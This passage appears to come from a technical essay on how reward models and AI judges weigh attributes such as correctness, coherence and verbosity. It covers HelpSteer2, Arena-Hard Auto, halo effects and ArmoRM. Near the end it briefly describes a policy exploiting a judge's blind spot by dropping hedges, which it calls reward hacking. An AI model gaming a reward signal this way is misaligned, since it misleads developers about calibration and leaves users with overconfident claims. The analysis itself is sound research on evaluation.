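Suppose that a single quality causes all the ratings, and let the helpfulness rating stand in for it. Each attribute's correlation with helpfulness is then its loading, and any two attributes should correlate at the product of their loadings. For correctness and coherence in HelpSteer2 this gives

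0.943 × 0.498 = 0.47

Wang and colleagues report only the correlations with helpfulness, so there is no published figure to compare with this prediction, although anyone can compute one from the public data. The two known correlations do set limits. If correctness and coherence correlate with helpfulness at a and b, their correlation with each other must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which here means between 0.18 and 0.76. The predicted 0.47 is the midpoint. It is the value that would result if correctness and coherence had no linear relation left after accounting for helpfulness.

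The original HelpSteer allows a stricter test, because Wang and colleagues also ran a regression of helpfulness on the other four attributes. Together these explained 73.0% of its variance. Correctness alone explains 0.8525², or 72.7%, so the other three added only about 0.3 percentage points. The one-factor model predicts a larger gain. If helpfulness is the latent variable and the errors are unrelated, the four attributes should explain

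R² = S / (1 + S), where S = Σ λᵢ² / (1 − λᵢ²)

Using the four correlations as loadings gives an S of 3.46 and an R² of 77.6%. With 37,120 responses, the shortfall from 77.6% to 73.0% is far too large to be due to chance.

The regression also gives a range for the missing correlation, r, between correctness and coherence. Adding coherence to correctness raises the explained variance by (b − ar)² / (1 − r²). For this gain to be as small as the reported figures imply, r must lie between about 0.69 and 0.79, but the one-factor model predicts 0.54. Correctness and coherence are therefore much more strongly correlated than their common relation to the helpfulness rating can explain.

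A defender of the reflective reading can answer that the helpfulness rating is a poor stand-in because it contains error. If the rating's loading is λ, the predicted correlation between the other two attributes is ab/λ² instead of ab, which could bring the prediction up to the required range. But the correctness rating would then need a loading of at least 0.96, making it an almost error-free measure of quality. That is hard to believe of one person's score on a five-point scale, especially since annotators in the first round of HelpSteer2 agreed about equally poorly on correctness and helpfulness. Such a high loading is more plausible if the latent variable is the annotator's own impression of the response, since a rating can follow an impression closely even when the impression is wrong.

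### Why correctness and helpfulness nearly coincide

In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness. One possible reason is that both have a common cause, the capability of the model that wrote the response. The responses came from human writers and from models with 8 to 340 billion parameters, and more capable models tend to produce answers that are both more accurate and more useful. The correlation was lower in the original HelpSteer, where a single model wrote every response, but the prompts and the number of annotators also differed.

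Alternatively, correctness may be part of what annotators mean by helpfulness. The guidelines suggest this, since a response gets the top mark for correctness only if it does everything the prompt requires, which is also most of what makes it helpful. In one of their worked examples, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph about a song contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. A full sentence with the same content gets 4 for correctness and coherence but only 3 for helpfulness, apparently because it is wordier than necessary. Here the overall mark changes with one attribute while two others stay the same, which is the formative pattern.

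The halo effect reverses the direction of influence, because annotators rate a response that seems good highly for correctness whether or not its facts are right. They can do this without meaning to, and it is most tempting when the facts take effort to check.

A rough calculation suggests that the two ratings share errors. If the agreement of 0.79 is taken as the reliability of a single annotator's rating, the average of three ratings has a reliability of

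3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

If the errors in the helpfulness and correctness ratings were unrelated, the two averages could correlate at no more than about 0.92, but they correlate at 0.943. The excess is small and the calculation is approximate, but a halo effect would produce it. An annotator who overlooks a false claim, marks the response as correct, and therefore rates it as more helpful than it is would also produce it. Shared errors count against the simplest reflective model, but they do not show which rating influences the other.

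Experiments could separate the explanations, provided that "correctness" meant factual accuracy alone.

| Explanation | An editor corrects a false fact | A true answer appears under the wrong prompt | Different people rate the two attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Only correctness rises | Only helpfulness falls | The correlation stays high |
| Correctness is part of helpfulness | Both ratings rise | Only helpfulness falls | The correlation stays high |
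| Halo effect | Both change only if the overall impression does | Both ratings fall | The correlation drops |

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran something close to the wrong-prompt experiment. As an attention check, they showed some annotators a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked these responses down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Reports of repetition and formatting problems, which are easy to see, did not increase in the same way. The researchers suspect that annotators form an early opinion of a response and then find faults that fit it.

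A second experiment shows how misleading such impressions can be. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models sound either cautious or authoritative. They compared the factual errors that crowdworkers reported with the results of their own more careful checks.

| Tone of the response | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
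| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' order is the exact reverse of the researchers'. This also limits the benefit of having different people rate different attributes. If a confident tone impresses everybody, one person's helpfulness rating will still correlate with another's correctness rating for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and the problem will not show up as disagreement between annotators.

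HelpSteer2's annotators had detailed guidelines, and at least two people reviewed each annotation, so they may have caught more errors than these crowdworkers. But the same people rated all five attributes of a response, so their overall impression of it could have influenced every rating (a halo effect). A simple first check would be to correlate one annotator's helpfulness ratings with another's correctness ratings, and see how far that correlation falls below the one found when a single annotator rates both. The same problem arises when AI judges score several criteria at once.

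### Coherence after most responses became coherent

Between the two datasets, the correlation of coherence with helpfulness fell from 0.635 to 0.498. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models, whose responses were nearly all coherent. The average coherence rating rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4, and its standard deviation fell from 0.77 to 0.65. An attribute that hardly varies cannot explain much of the variation in another.

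This does not mean that annotators cared less about coherence. The slope of helpfulness on coherence, which is the average difference in helpfulness that goes with one extra point of coherence, equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations:

HelpSteer: 0.635 × 0.979 / 0.770 = 0.81

HelpSteer2: 0.498 × 1.270 / 0.649 = 0.97

The slope went up. If it had stayed at 0.81, the changes in spread alone would have reduced the correlation to 0.41, so they more than account for the fall. Like a slope, a formative weight gives the effect of a one-point change. A correlation also depends on how much the attribute varies in a particular set of responses, so a developer who dropped coherence because its correlation had weakened could remove an attribute that still matters whenever a response lacks it.

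The researchers also take the lower correlations for complexity and verbosity as a sign that both influenced annotators less than before. The same calculation is consistent with this for verbosity, whose slope fell from 0.27 to 0.10, but not for complexity, whose slope rose slightly from 0.28 to 0.33. These slopes do not adjust for the other attributes, so they describe differences between responses and not necessarily the effect of changing a response.

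Length may still matter despite a correlation of 0.06. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators preferred longer responses up to the point where they became repetitive. Correlation measures only linear relationships, so if responses can be both too short and too long, the two effects may cancel out. The usual reflective equation cannot represent this pattern because it assumes that verbosity changes linearly with quality.

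Correctness became a better predictor of helpfulness in HelpSteer2, with the correlation rising from 0.853 to 0.943. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy mattered more once coherence could be taken for granted. Part of the increase could also be because the ratings of both attributes varied more in HelpSteer2, and averaging each over several annotators reduced noise.

### Weights hidden in overall scores

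If attributes make up quality, regressing overall scores on attributes should show how much weight annotators implicitly give each one. Hosking and colleagues estimated such weights a year before HelpSteer2. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten types of error, and another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. Because different people made the two sets of judgments, a halo effect within one rater could not create the link between them.

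In Hosking and colleagues' study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less. In HelpSteer2, by contrast, correctness almost determines helpfulness. But HelpSteer2's "correctness" includes doing what the prompt asked, so a refusal would lower it too. Its annotators also rated correctness and helpfulness together. When people in Hosking and colleagues' study checked for errors before giving an overall score, their scores correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error, so asking about an attribute can increase its apparent weight.

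The four rarest error types, each found in fewer than 1% of texts, received no weight. Harmful content was one of them, but Hosking and colleagues do not conclude that people are indifferent to it. They used lasso regression, which penalizes large weights and sets small ones to zero. With the usual form of the penalty and their setting of 0.01, an error found in 1% of texts would have to lower the score by about one point to receive any weight. This is a more extreme form of the coherence problem, because one cannot estimate how much harmlessness matters from data without harmful responses.

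### Weights chosen by developers

NVIDIA's reward models predict all five ratings separately, so using them to train a policy requires an aggregation rule. In the main text of *HelpSteer2*, the rule for the 70-billion-parameter model is

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The appendix lists longer versions for the benchmark tests. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better response higher. Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench.

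| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.4 |
| 340 billion parameters | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

Verbosity has a negative weight, although its correlation with helpfulness is slightly positive. This fits poorly with a one-factor model, in which the best estimate of the latent variable gives every indicator a weight with the same sign as its loading. In a composite, a negative weight here is unremarkable. Complex responses are probably often long too, and weighting complexity positively and verbosity negatively favors responses that are sophisticated without being wordy.

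The rule also counts some things twice, because it adds helpfulness, an overall judgment, to the attributes that likely influence it. In the example about religious comments, "No" scores 7.6 with the 70-billion-parameter model's weights, and the full sentence scores 6.7. The extra words lower the score by 0.8 through verbosity and by another 0.65 through the lower helpfulness rating, while slightly higher complexity adds 0.55. Correctness is also counted twice. Responses with one more point of correctness have on average 0.94 more points of helpfulness, so they gain 0.8 directly and about 0.6 through helpfulness.

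The difference between the two models' weights on helpfulness, 0.65 and 0.3, has little effect on scores. Helpfulness and correctness nearly coincide, so shifting 0.35 of weight from one to the other would typically change a score by only about 0.15, while scores under the three-attribute rule range from 0 to 7.6. For the same reason, the search could not determine the split between them very precisely.

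These weights came from a search for the best benchmark result, so they may not suit other purposes. For example, *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark of how well responses suit a particular user, used a reward model to estimate the five HelpSteer2 attributes and found that none correlated much with people's choices of the better personalized response. The estimates came from a model rather than annotators, so model error may explain some of the weak correlation. But if the attributes don't capture what makes an answer suit a particular person, changing their weights can't fix that.

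Giving correctness the largest weight did not guarantee truthful behavior either. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the three-attribute score with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy's result on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 0.603 to 0.563. They suspect the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, which is the format TruthfulQA uses.

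### One rating, five ratings or a choice

If helpfulness already sums up the other attributes, a reward model may not need them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. After giving the original ratings to both responses to a prompt, annotators had also chosen the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers could therefore train different kinds of reward model from the same language model, using judgments of the same prompts and responses.

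| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness ratings alone | 93.0% |
| Choices, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Choices, loss scaled by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then scaled choices | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1% |

The five-attribute model came out slightly behind in this comparison, even though the researchers gave it an advantage by choosing its weights through a search on RewardBench itself. The differences are small, and the researchers also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model. On the subset that tests whether a model can distinguish good chat responses from excellent ones, the five-attribute model was ahead, with 85.5% against 84.2%.

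Both readings can explain why one rating was enough. On the reflective reading, the other four attributes are redundant indicators of the same quality. On the formative reading, annotators had already combined the attributes when they rated helpfulness. An experiment from the original *HelpSteer* makes simple redundancy less likely. The researchers trained language models to produce responses with specified attribute ratings, leaving out one attribute at a time. Leaving out correctness lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 7.54 to 6.92 and the TruthfulQA score from 0.561 to 0.547. Leaving out helpfulness lowered the MT-Bench score only to 7.17 and raised the TruthfulQA score to 0.575. Leaving out either of two interchangeable indicators should not have opposite effects on truthfulness, although the TruthfulQA differences are small.

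The scaled loss addresses a weakness of ordinary pairwise training, where a corrected comma can count as much as a corrected medical dosage. It multiplies the loss for each pair by the strength m of the preference, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better:

loss = −m log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If, over many similar pairs, one kind of response wins slightly 77% of the time and loses badly the other 23%, the ordinary loss puts it 1.2 points ahead. The scaled loss gives each slight win a weight of 1 and each bad defeat a weight of 3. The weighted totals are then 77 and 69, which shrinks the lead to log(77/69), or 0.11. The score therefore depends on both how often annotators choose a response and how much better they find it.

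The strength of preference correlated at 0.902 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. The reflective half of a MIMIC model predicts such a correlation if both measures are effects of the same overall judgment. But the same annotators gave the preferences and the ratings in one sitting and may have wanted to be consistent. They also preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and their helpfulness ratings show almost the same imbalance. If the imbalance comes from the order of presentation and not from better responses in second place, it is a shared error that inflates the correlation.

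Even when two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A choice can capture differences too small for a five-point scale. Ratings, however, have a fixed meaning, so a 4 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another. The best combined model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was trained on choices last, and its RewardBench scores, which ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, had no such fixed meaning.

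The instructions for the choices also specify how annotators should combine attributes into a verdict. They were to put following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to resolve conflicts in favor of whatever came earlier. If two responses differed in correctness, annotators could not answer "slightly better". This defines quality formatively, but more as a strict ranking of priorities than as a weighted sum, in which enough clarity could make up for a mistake. The written reasons suggest that annotators largely followed this ranking. A language model classified 61.4% of the reasons as discussing correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Nearly a quarter mentioned verbosity even though its correlation with helpfulness is 0.06, which fits the idea that length can count for or against a response.

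The combined model led more than 140 others on RewardBench on 1 October 2024. HelpSteer2's successor dataset, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, supported a system that took first place on Arena Hard, a benchmark of demanding prompts, with 93.4% on 18 March 2025. Both results are well over a year old and are weak evidence about current systems. Researchers have continued to use the HelpSteer2 ratings, including in work on SMORM, a method that trains one overall score and several attribute scores together.

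## An AI judge scoring five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

Language models now make many of the judgments that human annotators once made, both to rank AI systems and to train them. An AI judge can rate a response on several criteria as well as overall, and one impression may influence all its ratings, as with HelpSteer2's annotators. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied four AI judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries.

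For each query, the judge compares a model's response with one from a fixed baseline model, usually an early version of GPT-4. It rates the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using a five-step scale from "much better" to "much worse" for each. It then weighs the criteria by their importance to the task and gives an overall verdict on the same scale. The researchers tell the judge to use no other criteria, so their instructions define the verdict formatively. They also tell it not to mix the criteria, although the definitions overlap somewhat. Correctness, for example, includes following the user's instructions about style and formatting.

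### Does the verdict follow from the criteria?

If the verdict is a composite of the five ratings, a regression on those ratings should predict it:

verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + ε

Feuer and colleagues fitted this equation and a more flexible one that adds the square of each rating and the product of each pair, for 20 terms in total. The second equation can represent a judge that gives weight to style only when the response is correct. "Reasoning" in the table means that the judge reasoned explicitly before deciding.

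| Judge | Variance explained by a weighted sum | Variance explained by 20 terms | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

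GPT-4o-mini's verdicts come closest to a composite, while DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts are only weakly related to its own ratings. The extra terms add only two to four percentage points, so simple interactions between criteria don't account for what the weighted sum leaves unexplained.

However, the regression uses the same weights for every query, while the judge is instructed to adapt them to the task. A judge could base each verdict on the single criterion that best suits the task. Its verdicts would then follow exactly from its ratings. But if it used each criterion equally often and every pair of ratings correlated at r, one fixed set of weights would explain only (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance in its verdicts. That is 20% for uncorrelated ratings and 96% for ratings that correlate at 0.95. Changing weights can therefore account for a poor fit only if the judge's ratings of the same response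 differ from one another.

Technical failures explain at most part of DeepSeek's result. When the researchers' software could not extract a rating from the judge's output, it recorded a tie. When DeepSeek judged without reasoning, this happened to 13% to 21% of its ratings. If ties are close to the average rating and the verdicts were intact, replacing a fifth of the ratings with ties would lower the explained variance by about a fifth, for example from 74% to 59%, but not to 10%.

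### Interchangeable criteria and an unpredictable verdict

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the judges distinguish the criteria. Averaged over the four judges, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. A factor analysis, which looks for a few latent variables that could explain a set of correlations, did not clearly separate the criteria either. The researchers conclude that the judges reduce the five criteria to nearly one dimension.

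A reflective model with a single latent quality would predict this agreement. But the verdict should then be another effect of that quality, so the ratings should predict it well. It seems odd that five ratings could agree almost perfectly with each other and yet predict so little of the verdict that the same judge gives moments later.

Part of the puzzle may arise because the regression and the correlations use different units. The researchers define the regression over single judgments. They do not state the unit of the correlations, but the term "rank correlations" suggests that they ranked whole models on each criterion. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the five-criterion prompt, took this approach, giving each model one score per criterion and one overall score. Across models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.963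 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

Averaging can turn weak correlations into nearly perfect ones. Suppose that 20% of the variance in every rating, and in the verdict, comes from how capable the model behind the response is, and that the other 80% is unrelated noise. On single judgments, any two of these scores correlate at 0.2, and the five ratings together explain

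5 × 0.2² / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 11%

of the variance in the verdict. Averaging each model's scores over 500 queries removes nearly all the noise, and the correlation between any two scores becomes

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/500) = 0.99

The same judgments would then show both almost interchangeable criteria and a verdict that is 89% unexplained, much like DeepSeek's. The choice of models also makes the criteria look more interchangeable. The models behind the 0.93 figure range from one with 125 million parameters to GPT-4, and a model that can barely write a coherent answer will lose on nearly every criterion, even if the judge distinguishes the criteria carefully.

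If the correlations above 0.93 do hold for single judgments, the five ratings together would predict the verdict hardly better than one of them does, and adapting the weights to the task would make almost no difference. Most of DeepSeek's verdict would then be noise or depend on something outside the rubric, rather than being a composite of the ratings or an effect of the quality they share. Correlating the ratings across single judgments would show whether the correlations are that high.

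The unexplained variance almost disappears when the researchers convert the judgments into Elo ratings, a system from chess. They do this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one number. A weighted sum of the criteria then explains 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings, and the 20-term version explains 100%. If this regression has one data point per model, the 100% is uninformative, because 20 terms can fit about a dozen points exactly. The 99.8% would also be weaker evidence than it looks, since five columns of random numbers would explain almost half of the variance on average.

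Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the judges' incoherence behind a stable ranking. A defender of the benchmark could answer that averaging is meant to remove noise. If a judge favored certain models for reasons outside the rubric, averaging would not remove that bias, and the bias would worsen the fit unless it had also raised the criterion ratings. The conversion may therefore be harmless for ranking models, but it provides no evidence that the judge can score a single response by the rubric.

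### Reliability coefficients borrowed from tests of people

The study also reports Cronbach's alpha for each criterion, with the models in the place of test-takers and the queries in the place of test items. Most values are 0.9 or higher. Alpha depends on the number of items K and their average correlation ρ, and for standardized items it equals

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With 500 queries, an average correlation of only 0.018 between queries is enough for an alpha of 0.9. An alpha that high shows that the benchmark has enough queries to separate these models, even if a model's score on one query barely predicts its score on another.

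Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects more generally that when one judge scores everything under one prompt, the coefficient cannot separate the judge's errors from the properties of the scored samples, because nothing about the judge varies. To demonstrate this, Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist. Every answer contained a random selection of the points, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and gave usable verdicts for 180 of them.

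The judge was wrong on 4.72% of checklist points. Its verdicts had an internal consistency of 0.5223, according to KR-20, the version of alpha for yes-or-no items. A perfect judge would have scored almost the same, since the correct verdicts had an internal consistency of 0.5231, so KR-20 does not measure the judge's reliability here.

Zhu then simulated judges with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and varied how much the answers differed in the number of points they contained. KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of including each point, and 0.68 when some answers contained few points and others nearly all. More varied answers can also mask a higher error rate. In two of the simulations, KR-20 was about 0.45 although the error rate was 10% in one and 20% in the other.

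Errors can also raise the coefficient. If Haiku's mistakes had been independent, KR-20 would have been about 0.47. It was higher because the mistakes clustered within responses and questions, which makes the verdicts on a response agree with each other. A halo effect would also raise the coefficient this way. Zhu accepts that Feuer and colleagues keep the samples constant by comparing judges on one benchmark, but points out that the judge with the highest alpha may not be the most accurate.

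*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) avoids part of the problem by varying the judge's prompt, which makes it possible to see how much the judge contributes. It treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is not fit to be a judge. Zhu objects that this reliability is still a ratio:

reliability = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

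If a judge's error variance is 0.25, its reliability is 0.8 on responses whose quality has a variance of 1, but only 0.5 on responses whose quality has a variance of 0.25. During training, a judge often has to compare several responses from one policy to the same prompt, and these may differ much less than the samples in a published test. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects a checklist point. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present, which shows a leniency that KR-20 does not measure.

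### Why consistent criteria are no advantage in a composite

Zhu's checklist is formative, so its low consistency is not a flaw. An answer about refrigerators may mention the compressor but not the condenser, and the total measures how much of the explanation the answer includes.

High consistency across Arena-Hard Auto's five criteria would be a disadvantage, because weights can express priorities only where the judge rates the criteria differently. Suppose a developer who has weighted the criteria equally decides to triple the weight of safety. If the ratings all correlate at 0.95, the new score correlates with the old one at 0.998, so the change has almost no effect. If they correlate at 0.2, the new and old scores correlate at 0.93, and some responses move up or down noticeably.

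Feuer and colleagues use alpha to measure agreement between queries within one criterion, so it does not address this question. All five criteria could have an alpha of 0.95 whether they were identical or unrelated. Feuer and colleagues' overall index of validity is therefore also higher when the criteria are distinct from one another. This fits a mixed model, in which performance on many queries reflects a language model's correctness or style, and correctness and style are components of the verdict.

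### A pre-registered audit of halo

High correlations between criteria may reflect a halo effect, or good responses may really be better in several ways. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate these explanations in a study of essay grading, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Twelve AI judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five competencies. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays that trained human raters had marked.

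Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. Halo is the average correlation between a judge's scores on different competencies after subtracting the model's predictions. In the planned comparison, halo averaged 0.264 for the judges and 0.148 for the human raters. The difference exceeded the pre-set margin of 0.10 by only 0.016, and the comparison mixed two instruments, since the judges' figure came from the Portuguese essays and the humans' from the English ones.

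Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score two sets of the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed.

| Essay set | Halo of AI judges, range | Halo of AI judges, median | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli still considers the question open, partly because this check was not pre-registered. The measure is also sensitive to which raters the model includes. The same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to their scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it included the AI judges. Halo figures from different studies therefore cannot be compared.

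In a further test that changed only the procedure, six of the cheaper judges scored 125 essays again, with a separate request for each competency. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. Scoring all the criteria in one pass therefore seems to create some of the agreement between them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges criteria one at a time by default for this reason. Feuer and colleagues also tried separate scoring on Arena-Hard Auto. The scores changed considerably but the ranking of models stayed largely the same, which they take as evidence that joint scoring did not cause the problems they found. However, a stable ranking of models does not rule out halo in the ratings of single responses.

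The largest differences between Sunkavalli's judges were in severity. On ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human reference on average, and the most severe scored 189 points below it. All twelve correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56. A judge's overall severity cancels out in pairwise comparisons but matters if a developer sets a pass mark or changes judges. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. Repeating a judgment and averaging the results made scores more stable but did not bring them closer to the human standard, because averaging reduces only errors that vary between repetitions.

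### Edits that should change the verdict

Editing a response and scoring it again tests more directly what affects a judge's scores. Feuer and colleagues (2024) took the top-scoring model's responses, introduced one kind of fault into all of them, and measured how much the model's benchmark score fell.

| Change to every response | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
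| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The paper concludes that the judge gives more weight to style than to factual accuracy. The score losses from editing responses are better evidence for this than the 0.999 correlation between style and the overall score, because stronger models tend to be better at everything. But these losses are not formative weights, because the edits differ in size. The sarcastic version changes the tone throughout, while the false version changes only one fact. Correlations and interventions can also give very different results. Conciseness was almost unrelated to the overall score across models, but compressing the responses removed most of the score, probably because it also made them less complete.

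Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, used much smaller edits and asked people which ones mattered. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the scope of the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the formatting, register or order of clauses. Three annotators judged each pair of sentences without knowing which had been edited, and the researchers kept 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that did not.

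Seven judges graded the claims. The researchers converted each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off chosen so that at least 90% of that judge's verdicts stayed the same after the control edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the control edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56.1% of the altering edits, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%. The judges detected 38.3% of the changes in scope and 26.2% of the changes in confidence. They detected the deletion of a hedge such as "may" least often, at 21.0%.

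These figures may understate what the judges detect, since a grade can change without crossing the cut-off. Most of the seven judges were also small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. Still, the reflective reading requires that a score change when the quality behind it changes, and a stable score is not enough to show that it does. Chen and colleagues compare a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer welded to one reading. They add that a policy may exploit whatever a judge fails to distinguish. A policy trained on such a judge's verdicts could drop its hedges with little loss of reward, which would be reward hacking if the developer wanted calibrated claims.

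High agreement with a benchmark's labels does not rule out such blind spots. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, and these reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in four public sets of paired comparisons. On RewardBench, choosing the shorter response is correct for 59.7% of pairs. This may partly explain why NVIDIA's search for the best RewardBench result gave verbosity a negative weight.

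## ArmoRM: nineteen attributes and learned weights

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward models apply the same weights to every prompt, although safety matters more in a question about explosives than in one about algebra. ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) sets new weights for each prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, a different team from NVIDIA's, designed it so that people could see what makes up a score (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). If 40% of a score came from helpfulness and 60% from length, for example, a developer could notice the bias and base the score on helpfulness alone.

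### From a response to nineteen ratings

ArmoRM starts from an existing reward model with eight billion parameters, trained on pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. Wang and colleagues removed the final layer, which produced the score, and froze the rest, known as the backbone, so later training did not change its parameters. The backbone turns a prompt and a response into a list of 4,096 features.

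On top of the backbone they fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs. If f(x, y) is the list of features for prompt x and response y, the predicted rating on attribute i is

rᵢ = wᵢ · f(x, y)

where wᵢ contains one coefficient per feature. This is ordinary linear regression on ratings that people or language models had already given. Unlike plain pairwise labels, the ratings also record how far apart two responses are.

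| Source of the ratings | Attributes |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | Safety |
| Prometheus | A single score |
| Two datasets from the company Argilla | Overall quality, an AI judge's score |

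No dataset contains all 19 ratings, so for each response the researchers counted only the errors on attributes that had a rating. They rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1.

The list mixes variables that a MIMIC model would separate. Correctness and readability are plausible causes of a response's quality, whereas "overall score" and "overall quality" are judgments of it. Some attributes also appear twice. For example, about 200 annotators in the United States rated helpfulness for HelpSteer, and GPT-4 rated it for UltraFeedback. On a reflective reading, these ratings could be two indicators of the same attribute, and averaging them would reduce error. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the raters and rubrics differed.

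### Removing the correlation with length

Most of the 19 ratings correlated strongly with verbosity, so a weighted sum with only positive weights would have favored long responses. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each attribute:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity

Here λᵢ is a penalty, not a loading. ArmoRM sets it so that the adjusted rating has no rank correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. For ordinary correlations, λᵢ would be the correlation between the original rating and verbosity, multiplied by the ratio of the rating's standard deviation to verbosity's. If helpfulness and verbosity correlate at 0.6 and have equal standard deviations, λᵢ is 0.6. A response rated 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for verbosity then gets an adjusted helpfulness rating of 0.50, and an equally helpful one rated 0.9 for verbosity gets 0.26.

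For verbosity itself, the only penalty that removes the correlation is 1, which makes every response's adjusted verbosity rating zero. Verbosity can therefore affect a score only by lowering it through the other attributes.

The correction lowers the scores of long responses whether they are padded or answer more of the question. The correlation is also zero only on average across UltraFeedback, so the adjusted ratings could still rise or fall with length on other prompts.

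### Weights that depend on the prompt

A small neural network, the gate, sets the weights. It reads the backbone's features for the prompt alone and outputs 19 weights gᵢ(x), none of them negative, which add up to 1. The reward score is

R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) rᵢ′

Suppose there were only two attributes, helpfulness and safety, and no length correction. Response A is rated 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and response B is rated 0.5 and 0.9.

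| Prompt | Weights (helpfulness, safety) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra homework | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70 | 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58 |
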